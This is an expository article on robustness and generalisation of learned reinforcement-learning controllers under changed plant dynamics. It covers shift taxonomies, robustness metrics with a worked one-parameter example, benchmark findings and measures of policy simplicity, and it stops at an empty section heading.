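# Do Simpler Learned Controllers Cope Better with Changed Conditions? Generalisation and Robustness in Continuous Control

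## Learned controllers and the conditions that can change

A controller steers a physical system by repeatedly measuring it and adjusting its inputs. A thermostat does this for a room, and the software in a walking robot does it for the legs. Engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a robot, a distillation column or the cooling equipment of a data centre. In most working controllers, a person chose the rule that turns measurements into adjustments, or derived it from equations. A learned controller acquires its rule by trial and error, usually in a computer simulation, and then has to work on a plant whose masses, friction, delays or raw materials differ from the simulated ones. Whether a simple learned rule copes with such differences better than a complicated one depends partly on what "simple" means and partly on which conditions have changed.

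### The feedback loop, and learning inside it

At any moment the plant is in some state, the full set of quantities that determine what it will do next: for a robot, the position and speed of every joint. The controller seldom has all of this. It receives an observation, which is a set of measurements that may be noisy or incomplete, and computes an action, such as a motor torque or a valve opening. The plant then moves to a new state according to its dynamics,

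$$s_{t+1} = h(s_t, a_t, w_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action and $w_t$ a random disturbance. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, explains why going round this loop is worth the trouble: the controller gets to see the effect of each disturbance before it chooses the next action, and can correct for it. A schedule of actions worked out in advance cannot. Some tolerance of changed conditions therefore comes from feedback itself, before any question of learning arises.

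A policy is a function from observations to actions. To compare policies, the designer gives each step a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high expected return when nobody has written down the dynamics $h$. The learning program usually runs a policy for some number of steps, records the states and rewards, alters the policy and tries again. Policy gradient methods, such as the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), make the actions slightly random and then shift the policy towards actions that preceded high returns. Random search perturbs the policy's parameters directly. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy, or some other function the method has to fit, is a neural network.

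Learning a policy directly takes a lot of data. On a textbook problem with two state variables, Recht fitted a model to ten observations and computed a nearly optimal controller from it, while policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) gave each simulated robot four million training steps. At 0.008 seconds per step, which is typical for a simulated robot, that is about nine hours of motion. A heating network whose controller acts every fifteen minutes would need about 114 years for the same number of steps. Training therefore mostly happens in a simulator, and the masses, frictions and delays its programmer set become the nominal conditions that the policy learns to fit.

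Learned controllers also have incumbents to displace. The standard industrial one is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which looks at the error $\varepsilon_t$ between the desired and the measured value and sets

$$a_t = K_P\,\varepsilon_t + K_I \sum_{k \le t} \varepsilon_k + K_D\,(\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}).$$

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds three terms, which respond to the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the constant for each term. Model predictive control (MPC) needs a model of the system it controls. It uses the model to plan a few steps ahead, carries out only the first step, then measures again and replans. Recht notes that this constant replanning corrects many modelling errors, and he cites a simulated humanoid that such a controller kept upright with a poorly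 specified model.

### The simulated robots behind most of the evidence

Much of what researchers know about learned policies under changed conditions comes from a few locomotion tasks in the physics engine MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). Most people run these tasks through the software library Gymnasium. In each task, the policy applies torques to the joints to move the body forward.

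| Task | Body | Numbers in the observation | Torques commanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, confined to a vertical plane | 11 | 3 |
| Walker2d | two legs, confined to a vertical plane | 17 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | a front and a back leg, confined to a vertical plane | 17 | 6 |
| Ant | four legs, free to move in three dimensions | 27 | 8 |
| Humanoid | torso, arms and legs, in three dimensions | 348 | 17 |

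The figures vary with the version of the task. In EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of such tasks in parallel, Ant now has 27 observations, but an older version that added contact forces had 111. Two papers reporting on "Ant" may therefore have used different tasks.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, the controller receives 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of three joints, and six velocities. The reward for each step is 1 for staying upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. The run stops after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds, or earlier if the torso sinks below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The task's reward threshold of 3,800 therefore corresponds to eight seconds without a fall at an average of roughly 2.8 metres per second.

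The 11 numbers do not include any mass, friction coefficient or motor strength. If someone makes the torso heavier, the policy receives information about the change only through its effect on how the body moves.

Starting states vary very little. Every Hopper run begins from the same pose, with the torso at 1.25 metres, and the simulator adds a random number between −0.005 and 0.005 to each position and velocity. This changes the height by at most five millimetres and a joint angle by at most about a third of a degree. The Farama Foundation lists the same scale for Walker2d. HalfCheetah's starting positions vary more, by up to 0.1 either way, and its runs never end early, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*. This affects the results, because a Hopper that stumbles loses the rest of its return, while a HalfCheetah that stumbles can go on collecting reward. In the default tasks,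 only the starting state varies, and the body, floor and gravity are the same in every run.

Recht doubted the value of these tasks as tests because, in his view, they reward policies more for exploiting approximations in the simulator than for learning a reasonable way to walk, and having so few of them invites researchers to overfit to the set. He also points out that their designers built them to show off a form of MPC. The tasks can still be useful for studying changed conditions, since an experimenter can alter a mass or a friction coefficient exactly and rerun the same policy. However, a policy's success at nominal conditions may depend on quirks that a small change removes.

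### Kinds of shift

Authors have used "distribution shift" loosely, sometimes for a changed plant and sometimes for any mismatch between two sets of data. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, tidy this up by writing one step of the loop as a product of probabilities:

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s, o)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

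From left to right, the factors describe the state (a separate factor only at the start of a run), the observation $o$ that the sensors produce from it, the action the policy takes, the next state $s'$, and the reward $r$. A shift is a change in the mechanism behind at least one factor. Ordinary learning, which changes the policy's parameters, does not count as a shift, and neither does a difference between the states in an old data set and those a new policy visits.

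| What changes | Component | Robot example | Plant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | initial-state distribution | the robot starts out leaning, or already moving | a distillation column starts cold after a shutdown |
| Dynamics parameters | transition dynamics | a heavier payload | a heat exchanger that passes on less heat |
| Observation noise | observation mechanism | a jittery joint-angle sensor | a fluctuating temperature reading |
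| Actuator noise or wear | transition dynamics | a worn motor that delivers less torque than commanded | a sticking valve that opens less far than commanded |
| Delay | none of its own | camera images that arrive late | hot water that takes longer to reach a distant sensor |
| Reward | reward mechanism | the operator starts to charge for energy as well as reward speed | the price of electricity rises |

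The fifth component, policy implementation, covers cases where the same trained parameters produce different actions, for instance because a small on-board chip rounds numbers more coarsely than the training computer did.

Some of these placements are not obvious. Actuator noise falls under dynamics because Wibowo and colleagues define the action as the policy's output, before the motor alters it. Zhao and colleagues instead treat actuation as a separate stage between policy and plant, which is closer to how an engineer would look for a fault. Delay fits the five-part scheme only if the state is enlarged to include recent measurements or commands still in transit; a longer delay then becomes a change in the observation mechanism or the dynamics. If a policy no longer learns and does not receive the reward as an input, a change of reward alters how its behaviour is scored but not the behaviour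 itself.

Dynamics parameters will matter most from here on, and a small error in one can make an unstable system look stable. Recht's idealised data centre has three heat sources, each of which leaks a little heat to its neighbours. Without cooling, each source's deviation from its target temperature is multiplied by 1.01 at every step. Ignoring the neighbours, a deviation of one degree grows to about 2.7 degrees in a hundred steps. If the multiplier is wrongly estimated as 0.99, then in the model the same deviation shrinks to under 0.4 degrees without cooling, and a controller designed to save power will put little effort into cooling that source. In Recht's simulations, controllers designed as if a fitted model were exact frequently failed to stabilise the true system.

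How much a policy loses also depends heavily on which component changes. Wibowo and colleagues reproduce figures from the Robust-Gymnasium benchmark for a HalfCheetah policy that PPO trained without noise. The policy scored 5,751 in clean conditions. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the score to 901 when added to the observations, a loss of 84 percent, and to 3,790 when added to the actions, a loss of 34 percent. This does not prove that observation noise is worse in general, because noise of the same size may not be an equally severe disturbance in both places. The ranking of methods can also reverse from one change to another. On simulated robot-hand tasks with camera input, a method called PIE-G lost about 30 percent of its success rate under a hard change of colours and 81 percent under a hard change of camera angle, while another, SGQN, lost 64 and 43 percent. These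 losses are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published curves, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by reading errors. A claim that a policy is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the change. None of the eleven studies that Wibowo and colleagues sorted into their scheme tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation, though these studies were only an illustrative selection.

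### Noise, fixed differences and drift

A full description of a changed condition includes both which component changes and when it changes. People often confuse three cases: noise that changes at every step, a parameter that stays fixed during a run but differs between runs, and a slow drift.

Zhao and colleagues separate the first two cleanly. They collect the constants of the sensors, the actuators and the plant into one list of parameters, $\Theta$, and give each of the three stages its own noise:

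$$o_t \sim \mathcal{N}(f_\Theta(s_t), \sigma_o), \qquad u_t \sim \mathcal{N}(g_\Theta(a_t), \sigma_u), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(h_\Theta(s_t, u_t), \sigma_s).$$

Here $u_t$ is the actuator's actual output and $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution, chosen for convenience. The simulator draws new noise at each step to represent disturbances such as gusts, while $\Theta$ keeps one value for the whole run and includes parameters such as a steady headwind.

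They tested both kinds of variation on Walker2d. In one setting the simulator redrew quantities such as the wind at every step; in the other it drew the robot's mass, friction, gravity and wind once and held them for the run. For a PPO policy trained under the default conditions, the largest variation they tabulated reduced the average return from about 3,750 to 2,530 in the first setting and from about 3,730 to 2,460 in the second. Although the averages are nearly equal, returns may differ more between runs in the second setting. Fluctuations within a run partly cancel, but an unfavourable mass affects the robot for the whole run, while a mass close to nominal may have little effect.

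Noise and constant offsets also call for different remedies. A controller handles noise best by not reacting to every reading. It can handle a constant offset by finding the right correction and holding it, as the accumulated-error term of a PID controller does. If a valve always opens a little less than commanded, the sum of past errors grows until the command is high enough to compensate. A policy that acts only on the present observation has no record of past errors to use in this way.

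The third case, which Zhao and colleagues leave out, is drift, where $\Theta$ changes while the controller is in service, for example because deposits build up in a pipe or a motor wears over months. Wibowo and colleagues call change during operation the non-stationary regime and distinguish it from change between training and deployment. A trained policy left unaltered on an ageing plant belongs to their combined regime, because the plant differs from the simulator on the first day and then keeps changing. However, their experiments use a sudden switch at a known moment, which doesn't occur with slow wear.

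Whether a change counts as drift or as ordinary dynamics depends partly on how the system is described. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The scene keeps changing, but no shift occurs because the rule stays the same. By that reasoning, one could count the thickness of a deposit as part of the plant's state and say that nothing has shifted. That does little to help a policy that cannot measure the deposit and was trained in a simulator without one.

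### Performance under given conditions

With $\Theta$ defined, one can state what it means to perform well under particular conditions. Following Zhao and colleagues, write $R(\tau)$ for the return of a run $\tau$. The performance of policy $\pi$ under parameters $\Theta$ is its expected return there,

$$\eta_\Theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(\tau)],$$

where the average runs over starting states and noise with $\Theta$ held fixed. If the parameters vary between runs according to a distribution $p(\Theta)$, the expected performance is the average of these averages:

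$$\eta_{p(\Theta)}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta \sim p(\Theta)}\,[\eta_\Theta(\pi)].$$

The second number can be good even when $\eta_\Theta$ is terrible for some $\Theta$, which is one reason a single average is not enough to measure robustness.

Training and testing each have a distribution, $p_{\text{train}}(\Theta)$ and $p_{\text{test}}(\Theta)$. When the two are the same and the experimenter only draws new samples, the test is in-distribution. It shows whether the policy learned something general about its training conditions or memorised particular runs. When the two differ, the test is out-of-distribution, and the quantity of interest is $\eta_{p_{\text{test}}(\Theta)}(\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the policy that did best under $p_{\text{train}}(\Theta)$.

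A robot might be trained with payloads drawn uniformly between 1 and 3 kilograms. Testing it on new payloads drawn the same way is an in-distribution test, even if none of those exact weights appeared in training. A 5-kilogram payload is outside the training range. A milder shift keeps every test payload within the range but makes most of them close to 3 kilograms. The test distribution then differs from the training distribution, but training included payloads similar to all of those in the test. Results under this milder shift are weak evidence about performance at 5 kilograms.

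The default MuJoCo tasks train a policy on only one value of $\Theta$, so any other mass or friction is out-of-distribution, however small the difference. Noise is also out-of-distribution if training had none. An in-distribution test just starts the Hopper from a pose a few millimetres away from those used in training. Zhao and colleagues observed that standard practice at the time was weaker still, since researchers compared algorithms by the return reached during training, with no separate test.

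## How robustness to changed dynamics is measured

A policy is robust if its performance falls little as conditions move away from the nominal ones. Experimenters can measure this fall by rerunning a frozen policy in the simulator at a series of parameter values. This gives a curve of $\eta_\Theta(\pi)$ against the changed parameter, or a surface if several parameters vary. For a policy that keeps learning after the change, Wibowo and colleagues also measure how quickly and how far its return recovers. To compare policies, authors usually reduce each curve to a single number, and their choice of number can determine which policy ranks higher.

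### A plant with one uncertain parameter

The problem already arises in a plant small enough to work out by hand:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,x_t.$$

The state $x_t$ is a deviation from a target, and it grows by 20 percent per step if nothing corrects it. The action is $u_t$, and $b$ is the strength with which the action affects the plant. Nominally $b = 1$; a worn motor would lower it. The policy is a single constant, the gain $k$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x_{t+1} = p\,x_t$, with $p = 1.2 - bk$. The deviation dies away if $p$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $0.2 < bk < 2.2$. From a starting deviation of 1, the squared errors are $1, p^2, p^4, \dots$, and they add up to the cost

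$$J = \frac{1}{1-p^2}.$$

A low cost corresponds to a high return.

| Controller | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 1$ (nominal) | $b = 1.5$ | $b = 1.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1.2$ | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.56 | unbounded |
| $k = 0.7$ | 3.60 | 1.33 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

A gain of 1.2 is ideal for the nominal plant because it removes the whole deviation in one step, while a gain of 0.7 only halves it. At $b = 1.9$, however, a gain of 1.2 overcorrects so much that each deviation is 8 percent larger than the last and has the opposite sign. An engineer who tests values of $b$ from 0.5 to 1.5 will therefore probably choose $k = 1.2$, while one who tests up to 1.9 has to choose $k = 0.7$.

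### One shifted setting, and averages over many

The simplest measure is the return $\eta_{\Theta'}(\pi)$ at one changed setting $\Theta'$. Authors often express it as a relative loss from the nominal setting $\Theta_0$:

$$D(\pi) = \frac{\eta_{\Theta_0}(\pi) - \eta_{\Theta'}(\pi)}{\eta_{\Theta_0}(\pi)}.$$

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025), for example, reports that its method lost 37.9 percent of its performance under the largest disturbance of one kind, while two competing methods lost 73.6 and 84.0 percent. Such percentages don't show how well each policy performed before the disturbance. At $b = 1.2$, the cost of the controller with $k = 0.7$ is 14 percent lower than at nominal, and the cost of the one with $k = 1.2$ is 6 percent higher. The second controller still has the lower cost, 1.06 against 1.15. A policy that does nothing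 useful under any conditions can score perfectly on $D$. Testing at a single setting also doesn't show how performance changes across the others.

The mean return over a distribution of settings, $\eta_{p(\Theta)}(\pi)$, covers more of the curve. Experimenters estimate it by averaging over a sample of settings. Over $b = 0.5$, 1 and 1.5, the mean cost is 1.38 for $k = 1.2$ and 1.99 for $k = 0.7$. If the tester drops $b = 0.5$, the order reverses, with a mean cost of 1.28 for $k = 1.2$ and 1.18 for $k = 0.7$. Choosing the weights in a mean involves assuming how often each condition will occur, and simulator studies rarely have field data to support that assumption.

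A good mean can hide very poor results at some settings, so *RE-SAC*, a 2026 paper on training methods for changing conditions, reports both the mean over 40 task instances and the mean over the worst quarter of them. In its Ant tests, an algorithm called DSAC had the highest mean, but its worst-quarter return was 383, compared with 1,208 for the paper's own method and 1,093 for SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard algorithm.

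The length of the test also affects how bad a failure looks. If the test of the plant with $b = 1.9$ and $k = 1.2$ stops after ten steps, the cost is 22, which is bad but finite, even though the deviation would have kept growing for as long as the controller ran.

### Area under the curve

The area under the curve of return against size of shift summarises a whole range of severities. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that use a learned model of their surroundings, applies it to deliberately harmful disturbances of increasing size $\epsilon_0 < \epsilon_1 < \dots < \epsilon_K$. The same formula works for changes in dynamics. With $R(\epsilon)$ for the return under a shift of size $\epsilon$, the normalised area is

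$$\text{nAUC} = \frac{1}{(\epsilon_K - \epsilon_0)\,C}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (\epsilon_i - \epsilon_{i-1})\,\frac{R(\epsilon_{i-1}) + R(\epsilon_i)}{2},$$

where $C$ is a constant that sets the scale of the scores.

For the example plant, a score that rises with performance is $R = 1/J = 1 - p^2$, with $R = 0$ where the plant is unstable. The best possible score is 1, so $C = 1$. As $b$ increases from 1 through 1.5 to 1.9, the area is 0.60 for $k = 1.2$ and 0.92 for $k = 0.7$. As $b$ decreases from 1 to 0.5, the area is 0.82 for $k = 1.2$ and 0.51 for $k = 0.7$. The controller with the larger area therefore depends on the direction of the shift, which a tester will miss by recording only the shift's size and averaging over both directions. The area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A policy that declines gently can have the same area as one that holds up until it suddenly collapses, although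 an operator would want to know where the collapse happens.

### The worst case, and the largest change before failure

For a worst-case measure, the tester states an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the range of dynamics that the policy must cope with, and takes the lowest expected return in it:

$$\eta_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \min_{\Theta \in \mathcal{U}} \eta_\Theta(\pi).$$

For $b$ between 0.5 and 1.5, the worst costs are 1.56 for $k = 1.2$ and 3.60 for $k = 0.7$. Extending the range to 1.9 makes the worst cost unbounded for $k = 1.2$ and leaves it unchanged for $k = 0.7$. The result therefore depends on a single value of $b$, which may correspond to a combination of mass and friction that never occurs in use.

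The worst case can also be hard to find. In the example plant, it always lies at one end of the range, so two runs are enough. With several parameters and a nonlinear robot, testers usually run a grid of settings and take the lowest average. This estimate can be too high if a worse setting lies between the grid points. It can also be too low, because the lowest of many noisy averages tends to be low partly by chance.

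Robustness can also be measured by training an adversary, a second policy that is rewarded when the first one fails. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) freezes each finished policy and trains a new adversary against it. This is a stricter test than reusing the adversary from training, which the policy has already learned to resist. But if the new adversary learns badly, a fragile policy will look robust.

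Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, keep some information about distance. They multiplied the masses and the friction of simulated robots by factors from 0.2 to 1.8, which gave an 11 × 11 grid with the nominal plant in the centre cell $c$. Their ρ-robustness is the lowest mean return among the cells exactly $\rho$ steps from the centre:

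$$\rho\text{-robustness}(\pi) = \min_{\|(i,j) - c\|_\infty = \rho} \eta_{i,j}(\pi).$$

The double bars denote the larger of the distances in mass and friction, so each value of $\rho$ selects a square ring of cells. One grid step in mass counts the same as one in friction. The innermost ring has 8 cells and the outermost has 40, so part of any decline from one ring to the next comes from searching more cells.

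An engineer may prefer to ask how far conditions can move before the policy fails. With $d$ for the distance between settings, this radius is

$$r(\pi) = \sup\{\,r : \pi \text{ succeeds at every } \Theta \text{ with } d(\Theta, \Theta_0) \le r\,\}.$$

In the example, $k = 1.2$ keeps the plant stable for $b$ between 0.17 and 1.83, and $k = 0.7$ does so between 0.29 and 3.14. If distance means the difference from 1, the radii are 0.83 for $k = 1.2$ and 0.71 for $k = 0.7$. If it means the ratio to 1, so that halving and doubling count as equally large changes, the plant tolerates a factor of 1.83 in either direction with $k = 1.2$ and 3.14 with $k = 0.7$. Changing the definition of distance is therefore enough to reverse the ranking. The radius also doesn't measure how well the controller performs within it. With $k = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$, for example, the plant is stable but the cost is 50.

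### Gain, phase and delay margins

Control engineers had measures of this last kind long before reinforcement learning, and can calculate them from a model of the loop. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the loop can change before the plant becomes unstable. In the example, $b$ and $k$ matter only through their product, so the stable ranges of $b$ just given are also the gain margins.

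The phase margin concerns timing. Suppose that an engineer cuts the loop open and feeds in a sine wave that advances by $\omega$ radians per step. Apart from the minus sign in the control rule, the wave returns multiplied by

$$L(\omega) = \frac{bk}{e^{i\omega} - 1.2}.$$

The size of this complex number is the amplification, and its angle is the shift in timing. Because the controller subtracts, a wave that returns at its original size and half a cycle late, with $L = -1$, will sustain itself once the loop is closed. At the frequency $\omega_c$ where the amplification is exactly 1, the phase margin $\varphi$ is the additional lag that would produce this condition. A delay of $d$ steps adds a lag of $\omega d$, which gives the delay margin:

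$$\varphi = \pi + \arg L(\omega_c), \qquad d_{\max} = \frac{\varphi}{\omega_c}.$$

| Controller | Stable range of loop strength (nominal = 1) | $\omega_c$, per step | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1.2$ | 0.17 to 1.83 | 65° | 49° | 0.75 steps |
| $k = 0.7$ | 0.29 to 3.14 | 36° | 56° | 1.58 steps |

The phase margins differ by only 7 degrees, but the gentler controller, with $k = 0.7$, tolerates twice as much delay as the one with $k = 1.2$. Its critical oscillation has a lower frequency, so each step of delay removes fewer degrees of phase. In whole steps, the plant becomes unstable with $k = 1.2$ when actions arrive one step late, and with $k = 0.7$ only when they arrive two steps late.

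Margins describe stability, not performance. They also assume a linear loop, and a neural network has no single $L(\omega)$. An engineer can approximate the network by a linear rule near one operating point, but the margins then hold only for small deviations from that point. Alternatively, an experimenter can scale the policy's commands up or down, or delay them, until the plant fails. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of this sort, with motors at 0.6 to 1.4 times their nominal strength and commands that arrive one control step late. Passing such tests is not enough to certify a controller for a real plant.

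### What the test suites found

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) introduced the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite to standardise worst-case testing. It has six MuJoCo tasks, each with uncertainty sets in which one, two or three parameters vary. For Ant, the largest set varies the masses of the torso and two legs. For the baselines, they trained five methods for five million steps on five of the tasks, with ten random seeds each, and tested every policy on a grid of values from the three-parameter set. They rescaled the scores so that TD3, a standard algorithm trained only on the nominal plant, gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

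| Method | What varies during training | Worst case | Mean over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | parameters, drawn at random for each run | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | parameters, chosen to lower the return | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | forces on the body, chosen by an adversary | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | the action, mixed with an adversary's | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 has the best worst-case score and domain randomisation has the best average, so each method does best on the measure it optimises. RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) does better than ordinary training in the worst case but worse on average. On HalfCheetah, for example, it raised the unscaled worst-case return from −546 to −212 but reduced the mean from 2,351 to 207. Zouitine and colleagues take results like this as a warning that a robust algorithm can produce a policy of little practical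 use.

Even the winning scores can be poor in absolute terms. On Hopper, M2TD3's worst-case score of 1 corresponds to a return of 274, while the task's threshold is 3,800. A Hopper that just stood upright for the full eight seconds would get a return of about 1,000, so the policy almost certainly falls at the worst setting.

The suite's results also show that a robustness result depends heavily on its uncertainty set. The NR-MDP policy for HalfCheetah scored 10,990 against the adversary it had trained with, but its worst-case return on the mesh of changed masses and frictions was −819.

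*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with more than 60 tasks ranging from simple locomotion to robot hands and groups of cooperating robots. A tester can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment, either at random or through an adversary, and at every step or only occasionally. OMPO, a method meant for changing dynamics, did significantly worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied, and on Hopper when torso and foot lengths varied. Noise of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. In one test on Ant, PPO's performance fell more when a large language model that received the state and reward chose the errors in its observations than when the errors were drawn at random from the same range.

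Many of these tests are "in-training", meaning the disturbance is present during both training and testing. They show whether an algorithm can learn under difficult conditions. Measuring robustness in the sense used here requires "post-training" tests, in which the disturbance appears only after learning has finished. Gu and colleagues ran both versions with noise in HalfCheetah's observations and actions, and PPO's performance fell faster in the post-training version.

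*RobustRLlib*, which shares some authors with *Robust-Gymnasium*, followed in 2026. Its main comparison covers 20 algorithms and 220 shifted settings, each changing one factor. As a group, the 14 robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the 6 standard ones under the mildest shifts and 5.1 points higher under the most severe, on a scale where 100 usually stands for expert performance. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew. In a separate comparison, the shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. For instance, a method trained against false observations also came first when the actions were disturbed. Most of that comparison used Hopper, so the ranking may not hold for other robots.

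Chen, Hu and colleagues also found a serious fault that the main score did not reflect. Two policies for opening a drawer each succeeded in 99.6 percent of runs under shifted conditions. One stayed within its limit on strain to the arm's joints in 84 percent of runs, while the other exceeded its limit in every run.

### What can distort a comparison

Policies that differ under shifted conditions often differed before the shift. On Ant, the method of Chen, Liu and colleagues scored higher than its competitors under nominal conditions as well as on much of the grid, so part of its lead at changed masses may reflect better training. However, nominal scores do not always predict the order under shifted conditions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested robot-arm policies with nominal success rates from 63.8 to 98.5 percent, and their order under shifted conditions did not consistently follow the nominal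 one. Reporting both the nominal and the shifted score lets a reader separate nominal performance from robustness, which neither a percentage drop nor a shifted score allows alone.

Rescaling can turn noise into apparent differences. *RRLS* divides every score by the gap between M2TD3 and TD3. In the worst case on its Humanoid Standup task, that gap is 71,901 − 64,577 = 7,324. M2TD3's standard deviation across seeds is 24,317, so with ten seeds the standard error of the gap is about 9,300, and the gap is indistinguishable from zero. The task still counts for a fifth of the averages in the table above. *RobustRLlib* avoids this problem by using fixed reference returns for each task, such as −20 and 3,234 for Hopper.

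Training the same algorithm with different random seeds can produce very different policies. The number of separately trained policies therefore limits what a study can conclude, and thousands of test runs on one policy do not make up for training only a few. *RRLS* used ten seeds, *RobustRLlib* five, and Chen, Liu and colleagues four. Random variation within the test is easier to reduce. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a benchmark of household robot tasks, runs each policy twice from the same starting state and with the same random seed, once with the shift and once without, so that the difference between the runs reflects the shift.

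The choice of test ranges can also favour a method. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 trained on parameters from the same set that *RRLS* used for testing, so for them the test was in-distribution. TD3 trained on one setting and was tested on shifts absent from its training. The table therefore partly measures the value of knowing the test range in advance. For Hopper, the listed torso masses run from 0.1 to 3.0, so the test never includes the nominal mass of 3.53 on which TD3 trained. In one *RobustRLlib* maze task, motors at 0.8 and 1.2 times nominal strength count as different levels of severity, although both are equally far from 1. Its tests on a simulated humanoid are more informative about unforeseen conditions, because some go beyond the training range. Robots trained with masses up to 1.3 times nominal are tested at 1.5 times, and those trained with delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds are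 tested at 80.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, so a test that varies one parameter at a time can miss failures. In the example plant, a one-step delay narrows the condition for stability from $0.2 < bk < 2.2$ to $0.2 < bk < 1$. The controller with $k = 0.7$ stabilises the plant with the delay at $b = 1$, and without the delay at $b = 1.5$. With both changes, $bk = 1.05$ and the plant is unstable.

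Chen, Hu and colleagues tested such combinations on two of the strongest algorithms in their library. On Hopper, they varied friction, masses and motor strength together, and added noise, pushes and a delay of one or two steps. Delay alone lowered the score by about two-thirds, changed dynamics lowered it more, and the full combination lowered it most. The result was similar on a second task, in which an arm pushes an object, but there the masses of the arm's links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times nominal, which few controllers of any kind would cope with. The Hopper result is more worrying, because its masses stayed within about 20 percent of nominal.

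## What it means for a policy to be simple, and why that might help

An experimenter needs measures of both simplicity and robustness to test whether simple policies lose less performance when conditions change. Researchers use at least five measures of simplicity, and a policy can be simple by one measure but complex by another.

### Five meanings of "simple"

The easiest measure of a policy's simplicity is its number of parameters, the constants that training adjusts. A linear policy for Hopper computes each of 3 torques as a weighted sum of 11 observations plus a constant, so it has 3 × 12 = 36 parameters. A neural network with two layers of 64 units, a common size for these tasks, has 768 + 4,160 + 195 = 5,123 parameters.

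A designer can also restrict the form of the policy, for example to a weighted sum of its inputs, a PID rule or a short list of if-then rules. These forms often have few parameters, but a linear policy that reads a 100 × 100 pixel camera image has 10,000 weights for each action.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write the policy down. Its theoretical version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed computer. This can't be computed in general, but the size of any compressed file gives an upper limit. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, look for the shortest program that reproduces the sequence of actions a policy takes from a given start, while Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, measures the description of the policy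 itself. The two results can differ widely. A thermostat's rule takes a few words, but in changeable weather the record of its switching is long and irregular. For policies that choose among separate actions, Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, measures the boundaries at which the action changes. The thermostat has one such boundary, however finely it reads the temperature. From here on, "description length" refers to the policy, because changed conditions alter the sequence of actions but not the policy.

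The amount of information a policy uses per step is the mutual information between observation and action,

$$I(o;a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid o)}{p(a)}\right],$$

which is the number of bits that the action reveals about the observation. An on-off thermostat uses at most one bit per reading.

Sensitivity describes how strongly the action reacts to a change in the observation. Its usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

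$$\|\pi(o) - \pi(o')\| \le K\,\|o - o'\|$$

holds for every pair of observations. For a controller with a single gain, $K$ is the size of that gain.

### Three policies on which the meanings disagree

A large network can compute a linear function. Suppose each of its units outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Any number $y$ equals $\max(y,0) - \max(-y,0)$, so two units can pass it through a layer unchanged. Six units per layer can then pass the three torques of a linear Hopper policy to the output, while the other 58 do nothing. This network has 5,123 parameters and the linear policy has 36, but they give the same action for every observation, so they have the same return at every mass, friction and delay. The number of parameters can therefore affect robustness only by changing which function training finds.

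A controller with one parameter can be fragile. In the one-dimensional plant used earlier to compare robustness measures, a gain of 2.1 keeps the nominal plant stable, but a 5 percent increase in actuator strength makes it unstable. This controller is simple by every measure except sensitivity and information per step.

A fixed motion, which plays back a stored series of torques and ignores the sensors, has the lowest possible score on both of those. It may do well enough on a plant that settles by itself, as a valve left at one opening often does. But if the plant's deviations grow by themselves, the first disturbance makes the run fail, because the fixed motion corrects nothing. Lowering sensitivity therefore helps only as long as the policy still reacts as much as the plant needs.

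| Policy | Parameters | Form | Description | Information per step | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network that computes a linear function | thousands | unrestricted | short, once someone notices the linearity | same as the linear policy | same as the linear policy |
| Single gain, set too high | one | linear | short | high | high |
| Fixed motion | few or many | no feedback | short if the motion repeats | none | none |

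### The Occam argument

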